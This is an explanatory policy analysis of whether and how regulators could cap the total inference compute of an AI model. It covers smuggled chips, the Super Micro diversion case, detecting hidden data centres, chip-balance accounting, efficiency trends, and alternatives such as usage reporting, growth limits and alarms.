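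Once a model's weights are released, therefore, no one can guarantee a limit on its total use, though limits on large hosts could still slow its ordinary commercial growth. To restore that guarantee, governments would have to control chips rather than weights. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. These couldn't hold the 3-trillion-weight model at four bits per weight, but they could easily run smaller models.

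### Small devices

Phones and laptops leave almost no usable record, but they also do very little of the arithmetic. Suppose a billion phones each generated 1,000 tokens a day with a model of 3 billion weights:

2 × 3 × 10^9 FLOP per token × 1,000 tokens × 10^9 phones = 6 × 10^21 FLOP a day

Averaged over the day, running the model on phones takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than 0.1% of the 10^20 limit. Even a hundred times as much use would reach only 7% of the limit. A regulator could add a rough allowance based on the number of downloads, or ignore phones altogether.

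Gaming PCs are harder to dismiss, because their graphics cards are much faster and some owners connect several of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of hidden compute by Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, leaves out consumer cards but recommends further research into whether they could be used to break an agreement.

### Smuggled chips

US export controls provide the best evidence of how many chips can escape official notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting directly support nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

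At 40% utilisation, the median estimate is 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and even the low estimate slightly exceeds the 10^20 limit. But these chips serve many buyers and run many models. Unless a closed model's weights leak, the chips mainly affect compute budgets for open models.

In 2025, CNAS, a US think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide the evidence.

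#### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send its servers to China. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US Department of Justice's summary of the indictment, describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The group allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks in spring 2025.

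The servers contained several types of chip. At the H100 server price in the NDTV Profit case, with eight chips per server, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s and $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000.

The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team. According to the indictment, they used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them to the dummies. They displayed the dummies for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and some of them again for a US Department of Commerce inspection. The inspection took place in December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

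One of the three, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Super Micro's co-founder pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial in November, and the third man was still a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

The case shows how inspections that only count boxes and read serial numbers could fail to enforce a compute budget. A regulator who accepted the dummies as real would have recorded thousands of idle servers in a warehouse while the real ones ran elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and check the identity of everyone who meets them. In this case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

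Avellar and Grunewald also suggest two checks that a dummy would fail. An inspector could ask the owner to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, or trusted servers at known locations could send each chip a message and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Timing can't locate a chip that is switched off or still in transit, though a chip that never replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

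Customs records can show diversion on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't show who has them. The United States has since begun to close such routes. By December 2026, the Commerce Department had said it would require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

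### Searching for undeclared data centres

The search would probably start with sales records. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of them from chip designers, distributors and server manufacturers. These records show who bought the chips more reliably than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, however, and had identified the sites housing just 15% of the total.

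Of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Physical signs of a data centre depend on its size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the share of a 10^20 FLOP/s limit that each site could use at 40% utilisation:

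| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Chance of finding it from above | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large | High, unless the owner hides it well | 40% |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | High, unless the owner hides it | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Low | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost none; it fits in a shipping container | 0.04% |

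The limit of about 10,000 comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better.

Missing one small site matters little for a deployment-wide budget. An operator would need 25 hidden sites of 10,000 chips, or 2,500 sites of 100, to match the compute that the budget allows. Running thousands of sites in secret would take a lot of people and deliveries. But an operator could exceed the budget by 4% with one hidden site of 10,000 chips.

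#### Satellites and power records

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of an unreported data centre in overhead images. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Power lines are also visible, and Scher and colleagues argue that burying them would take a long time and that the work would show up in satellite images.

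Electricity records can reveal a load that stays constant day and night, if the power company cooperates. But many kinds of sites have such a load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and US officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Smelters and chip factories also run around the clock. Power records can therefore help identify sites to visit, but they can't prove what is in them.

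Both methods will miss more compute as chips become more energy-efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, and a hidden site just too small for satellites to recognise could use 16% of the limit instead of 4%.

#### Deliberate hiding

An owner who expects a search can choose a site that is harder to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an undersea data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. The finished site would be hard to find by satellite, but satellite monitoring of shipyards and cable-laying vessels would be much more likely to detect its construction or maintenance.

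Mines and other underground spaces are easier to maintain, and their owners could generate their own electricity. An ordinary industrial building is simpler still, since chip deliveries and staff coming and going would look normal there. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

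#### Inspections and informants

Inspectors can confirm a suspicion only if they know where to look. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections and satellite images as supplements to other methods. They also propose checking the design of declared data centres during construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room for undeclared chips.

The main methods proposed for finding unreported compute are tracking chips and talking to people. Inspectors would use hard-to-fake identifiers, and perhaps cameras, to follow random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Tracking could work even if an operator scattered its chips over many small sites, but inspectors would have to trace chips sold before it began.

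Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about tracking new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards, anonymous reporting and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that an employer can't easily block contact. They also list interviews and ordinary espionage. These methods depend on how many people know the secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini.

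Running a finished model takes far fewer people than developing one, so Baker and colleagues doubt that informants would reliably reveal small deployments. They designed their methods for uses involving thousands of chips over several months. Smaller uses could go undetected because they fall within the margin of error of power meters and other sensors.

### Estimating the missing compute by balance

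Instead of looking for individual sites, a regulator could estimate how much compute the world's chips can do and subtract everything that operators declare:

unreported compute = (chips produced − chips retired) × hours × peak FLOP per hour × utilisation − declared compute

This method includes all the missing data-centre compute, whether the chips are smuggled, classified or in a disguised warehouse. But it subtracts one very large number from another, so a small percentage error in either can exceed the amount the regulator is looking for.

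#### How many chips exist

The most complete public estimate is Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch AI combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news stories.

That total is cumulative, so it includes chips that have since failed or gone out of use. This makes little difference for now. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so only a third of it predates that year. If owners had retired a tenth of those older chips, excluding them would lower the total by about 3%.

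The stock of AI chips is also growing so fast that estimates soon go out of date. Chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the world would add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, taking the total past 50 million by the end of the year.

#### What a 5% error means

Suppose the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents and the regulator knows it to within 5%. The uncertainty is then a million chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation:

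10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s

A single model could therefore run at four times the 10^20 limit without showing up in the balance. A hidden deployment running at the limit itself would use 250,000 chips, and to detect it the regulator would have to know the chip stock to within about 1%.

Even 5% may be optimistic, because an error of that size has already arisen from public data that nobody was trying to falsify. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5% (*Changelog*, 2026).

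The choice of number format can double the result. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, the million missing chips could do almost 8 × 10^20 operations a second.

Utilisation is an even larger source of error. At full speed, 20 million chips could do 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so each percentage point of utilisation equals 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or twice the limit. If the regulator assumed a world average of 40% and the true figure were 45%, it would miss compute equal to ten times the limit, even with a perfect count of the chips. It could avoid this error by balancing chip-hours instead of FLOP, but it would then know only how long the missing chips might have run.

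#### How much use operators declare

Public data on how much compute each developer has is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading developers rent theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* uses public information to put Google DeepMind at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Mandatory declarations would narrow it for companies that report honestly.

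A regulator could check the balance by estimating demand separately. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, has tried this for China. One of its analysts added up legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and access to Western clouds, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another, who had not seen that figure, estimated that China's AI workloads needed 2.8 million. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the second analyst admits that the demand estimate involved a lot of guesswork and that both figures could be wrong by similar amounts.

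#### Which model the missing chips ran

Even a perfect balance would show only how much compute is missing, because the formula doesn't include which weights the chips loaded. A million missing H100-equivalents could have run the capped model at four times its limit, but they could also have trained a different model or sat in boxes.

In a single data centre, a cautious regulator can count all the unexplained chip-hours toward the capped model's limit. That rule would fail worldwide. If ten models each had a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the regulator would have to count the same 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s of missing compute toward each model's limit, which would put all ten over their limits even if they served no customers. Dividing the missing compute equally would add 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s to each model's total, or 40% of its limit, whether or not any of the missing chips had ever run that model.

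## Whether a fixed budget would limit what a model can do

If compute were counted perfectly and every seller stopped at the limit, the budget would cap how much arithmetic one model could do in a month. How much this limited the model would depend mainly on how much work it could do per unit of arithmetic, which keeps changing.

### From compute to work

A fixed budget could limit what a model can do because every copy needs compute for each token, and longer tasks take more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares the tokens that AI agents needed for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time skilled people take to do them. The agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take people a minute, millions for tasks that take an hour and billions for tasks that take a week.

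These figures give a rough estimate of how much labour a compute budget allows. In the earlier example, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allowed 1.3 × 10^15 tokens in 30 days. At 5 million tokens per hour-long task, that is enough for 260 million tasks, or a month's work for about 1.6 million people. The true number could be lower, because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, and many runs fail. It could be higher if the token counts include a lot of cached history, which takes little compute.

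Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formal version of the argument for AI research:

research capacity ≤ human researchers + efficiency × inference compute

Efficiency here means the number of researchers that one unit of compute can stand in for on tasks AI can already do. If efficiency never changed, a cap on compute would also cap research, even if the model learned to do more kinds of tasks.

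The ceiling probably overstates what the copies could achieve together. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. Tadepalli adds that no number of first-year computer science students could plausibly replace one of the field's best researchers. A budget limits how many copies can work without reducing what a single copy can do.

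### How fast a constant limit loosens

Efficiency is improving quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition, neither of which lets a developer do more with the same number of FLOP. To isolate the rest, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which have thin profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about 3-fold a year from better algorithms.

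Tadepalli combines a similar estimate with three others that measure training efficiency, and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold, mostly for the compute needed to train a model to a given level. The time until a constant FLOP limit allows ten times as much work is:

years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly gain)

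| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years until tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low | 1.5-fold | 5.5 |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3-fold | 2.1 |
| Tadepalli, high | 7.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Highest figure cited by Barnett | 60-fold | 0.6 |

The last row is the least reliable guide to inference. A better guess is that a fixed compute budget would allow ten times the work after two to three years, though a sudden advance could shorten that time. An energy budget would reach that point sooner, because chips also do more arithmetic per watt each year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that gain at 1.6-fold a year, which would bring the combined improvement to 4-fold a year and shorten the time to about 20 months.

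Newer models can reach the same benchmark score with far fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The cost fell only by a factor of about three, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones, and that models below some size may never handle general agentic work well.

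Most of these gains come from replacing one model with another, so they wouldn't help a developer whose budget covered a single set of weights. But each new model would then get its own budget. If one budget covered a whole family of models, the amount of work it allowed would grow at roughly the rates in the table.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available models, by contrast, rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On one science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. A fixed budget would therefore cover more of the work that models already do each year, but each year's most demanding work would use it up faster.

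This matters for Aguirre's aim of preventing a runaway to superintelligence. Tadepalli models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in inference compute or human staff. In the model, it can only if efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do both improve fast enough. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published estimates, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. Tadepalli doesn't treat that share as a probability, and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments. Still, the result gives little reason to think a constant inference limit alone would prevent a runaway.

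### Lowering the limit

Aguirre replies that governments can adjust the caps. *Keep the Future Human* accepts that better algorithms may make a lower limit necessary, or may eventually make compute a poor measure of risk, in which case regulators would have to assess each model's abilities instead. It cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and says that a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved as fast. Tadepalli's central estimate is almost exactly that rate.

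The regulator would have to cut the limit by 60% every year to hold the permitted work constant at that rate. After three years, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would fall to 6.4 × 10^18, and the number of H100s needed to reach it at 40% utilisation would fall from 250,000 to 16,000. The errors in the count would not shrink with the limit. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, which could use 4% of the original limit, could then use nearly two-thirds of the new one.

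The regulator would also need to know how fast efficiency was improving. Across Tadepalli's range, the right cut to the budget could be anywhere from 34% to 87% a year. The regulator could narrow this range by running a fixed set of tasks on the newest models every few months and recording the compute they used, but developers would then have a reason to make their models look inefficient on those tasks.

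Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what governments would have to do as compute thresholds for training fall, and much of it would apply to inference. They would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. To restrain progress for more than a few months, they would probably also have to restrict research that makes AI more efficient, for example by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly. States might not let foreign inspectors into classified research programmes, and rules aimed at human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

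Barnett would rather stop dangerous models from being trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but only a few are needed to run it.

### Spending more on each task

A fixed total also leaves the developer and its customers free to decide how much compute each task gets. Toby Ord's 2025 report for GovAI points out that if every task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, though the model gets better at some of them. Ord estimates that using ten times the inference can improve results as much as training with 3 to 10 times the compute, but the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a similar estimate, that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times the inference to match the original.

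Extra inference compute helps most on long tasks and on tasks where a model can check its answers, such as mathematics and programming. A user might reasonably use 1,000 times as much compute on a hard proof as on a simple question.

Results from 2026 suggest that performance levels off at larger token budgets than it used to. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. Scores in mathematics, cybersecurity and terminal-based programming kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. The extra tokens helped much less in medicine. In some of the tests, the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, which helped most where a model could use the feedback to keep searching. Someone attacking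 a computer system gets that kind of feedback by seeing whether an exploit works.

AISI estimates that raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14. The example budget would cover 520 million attempts a month at the smaller allowance, or 26 million at the larger. If every attempt used its full allowance on a task as long as the model could reliably manage, the larger allowance would cut the monthly total from about a billion hours of human-equivalent work to 360 million. The holder would get about a third as much work, but it would include tasks the model could not reliably complete with the smaller allowance.

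In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord also read the cost per hour of human-equivalent work off a chart by the testing group METR. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks but about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, although Ord suspects that the prices assumed for OpenAI's models were too high. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objects that larger tasks naturally take more compute, just as they take people more time. On that view, a model "scales" inference only when it uses more compute for the same amount of human work.

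AISI's measurements partly support the reply, since the minimum number of tokens rose roughly in line with human time. They also help the case for a budget, because if compute per hour of work stays fairly steady, a cap on total compute limits the total hours of work, however the holder divides them. Near the edge of a model's ability, where the costs Ord reports climb, the same budget covers fewer hours.

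### Who gets the budget

A cap on total compute doesn't limit how much of the budget any one group uses. If an hour-long task takes 5 million tokens, a customer with a tenth of the example budget would have the equivalent of about 160,000 full-time workers. The cap does rule out any project that needs more than the whole budget, which is useful if the worry is one enormous project, but it does little to stop a group that needs far less.

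Many dangerous tasks do need far less compute. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Even at 100 million tokens per attempt, the example budget would allow 13 million attempts a month, and a budget a thousand times smaller would still allow 13,000. At the GPT-6 Astra prices given earlier, 100 million tokens would cost from $100 (all cached input) to $5,000 (all output).

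Avellar and Grunewald note that developing weapons of mass destruction may not take an exceptional amount of compute. Ord also sees a risk in someone who steals a model and wants excellent results on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a biological weapon. That person could use a lot of compute on each question without running the model at scale.

A limit on compute per task would address this more directly than a limit on the total. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that security agents solved more attack challenges when they had more money to spend, but did not improve meaningfully on a test of defensive investigation. A per-task limit might therefore hamper attackers more than defenders, though two benchmarks are weak evidence for this. The limit would also block long proofs and large software projects, and a user could get round it by saving the agent's notes and starting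 a new task.

Scarcity would also make access more unequal. When Ord wrote, OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the versions of its models that used the most inference. Under a fixed total, one 50-million-token run would use as many tokens as 50,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. If sellers rationed by price, customers who could afford long runs would outbid many people asking ordinary questions.

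### Switching to another model

A customer who can't use one model can usually try another. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its index of general capability, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra in software engineering and behind it in mathematics. If a limit had made any one of the three unavailable, most of its customers could probably have switched to another with only a modest loss.

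A cap could even increase total compute if customers switched to weaker models. At MIRI's exchange rate between training and inference compute, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need about 25 times as much inference to get the same results, on tasks where it could get them at all. Many customers would settle for worse results instead. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and medium prices, so cheap alternatives are easy to find for routine work.

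MIRI found that models trained with more compute gained more from each extra token on long, difficult work, so there may be no substitute for the leading model on the hardest tasks. A per-model budget would therefore have the most effect on work that only the leading model can do, and that effect would last only until a rival caught up.

Customers switching to other models would be an advantage if the worry is a hidden fault in a widely used model. Every copy would share the fault, and a limit would reduce the number of customers exposed to it. Spreading the work over several models would help only if their faults differed, which is less likely when one was trained on another's outputs. If the worry is instead the total amount of AI labour, the regulator would need one limit for all comparable models. Rival developers would then have to share that limit, which would bring all the problems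 of dividing a budget among sellers.

### The cost to users and the power to set the limit

A budget that is generous at first can become restrictive within a year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, reaching $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If demand for a model's inference grew as fast, a budget set at the first year's level would cover a quarter of it after one year and a sixteenth after two. This is a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers, and its spending also covers research.

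Better efficiency would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold in a year, the same budget would allow 2.5 times the original work, but customers would want ten times the original amount. Most of the refused work would be harmless, because most use is harmless. These customers would lose service, and the cap would provide almost no protection against misuse that takes only 100 million tokens.

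Whoever set the limit would gain a lot of power over the economy. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that, within a country, the scheme looks much like nationalising computation, since the government would have considerable control over how people use it. He thinks this is much safer than governments merging with AI companies and taking over the most powerful software. But a government could lower the limit for a company that criticised it, raise it for a favoured one, or exempt its own agencies. If the cap were adjustable, raising it would be as easy as lowering it, and a developer whose revenue depended on it would lobby hard for an increase.

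Setting the limit by a formula published in advance would leave less room for favouritism. For example, the law could tie the limit to measured efficiency and require a vote to set a different one. Disputes would then shift to how officials chose the test tasks and measured the compute.

### Reporting, growth limits and alarms

Regulators could use the same count without imposing a cap. The mildest option is public reporting, which would not deny anyone service. Quarterly reports of each model's total compute, and the range of compute used per task, would show how quickly use of the model was growing and how intensively people were using it.

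The second figure would improve safety testing. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget for a single call and test for dangerous abilities at the largest budget available in deployment. But one agentic task can involve hundreds of calls, so the limit for a single call may be a poor measure of the compute behind the final result. If usage records showed customers using 100 million tokens on tasks that the developer had tested with only 10 million, the regulator could ask for new tests. Errors that would ruin a binding limit would also matter less for reporting. A 10% undercount, for example, would hardly change anyone's view of how widely people used a model.

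A limit on growth would be stricter. Suppose a model's compute could at most double every three months. Anthropic's total compute spending doubled about every six months, so this limit would not constrain an established model growing at that rate. It would mainly affect new models. A model that started at 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 20 months to reach 10^20. Gemini 4 Neon averaged about 8 × 10^7 tokens a second in its first two weeks, which is 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s at the model size assumed earlier. Under this limit, it would have needed a year to grow from 10^18 FLOP/s to that level.

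A growth limit would delay a model's wide deployment, giving testers and the public time to find problems while fewer copies were running. It would also severely penalize replacing an old model with a safer one, so regulators would probably have to let the new model start with some of the old one's allowance. Regulators wouldn't need to keep correcting a growth limit for efficiency gains, because it isn't meant to fix the final amount of work a model can do. For the same reason, it couldn't prevent anyone willing to wait from eventually running a model at large scale.

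The third option is an alarm, which would prompt questions about unusual use instead of stopping it. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses far more compute than its stated business would explain. They would revise the threshold for such checks regularly, or tie it to the amount of compute the world produces each year, so that ordinary growth doesn't subject more and more people to them. A sophisticated group could avoid these checks by setting up a front company whose business seemed to justify heavy use.

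An alarm needs totals for each customer across all sellers, which is more intrusive than a total for the model. The alarm would also flag many harmless customers. Suppose a model has a million customers, ten of them dangerous, and the alarm flags nine of those ten and one in a thousand of the rest. Investigators would have to clear about 1,000 harmless customers to find the nine. That may be manageable if a review means a phone call and a look at company records, but not if it means suspending each customer during the review.
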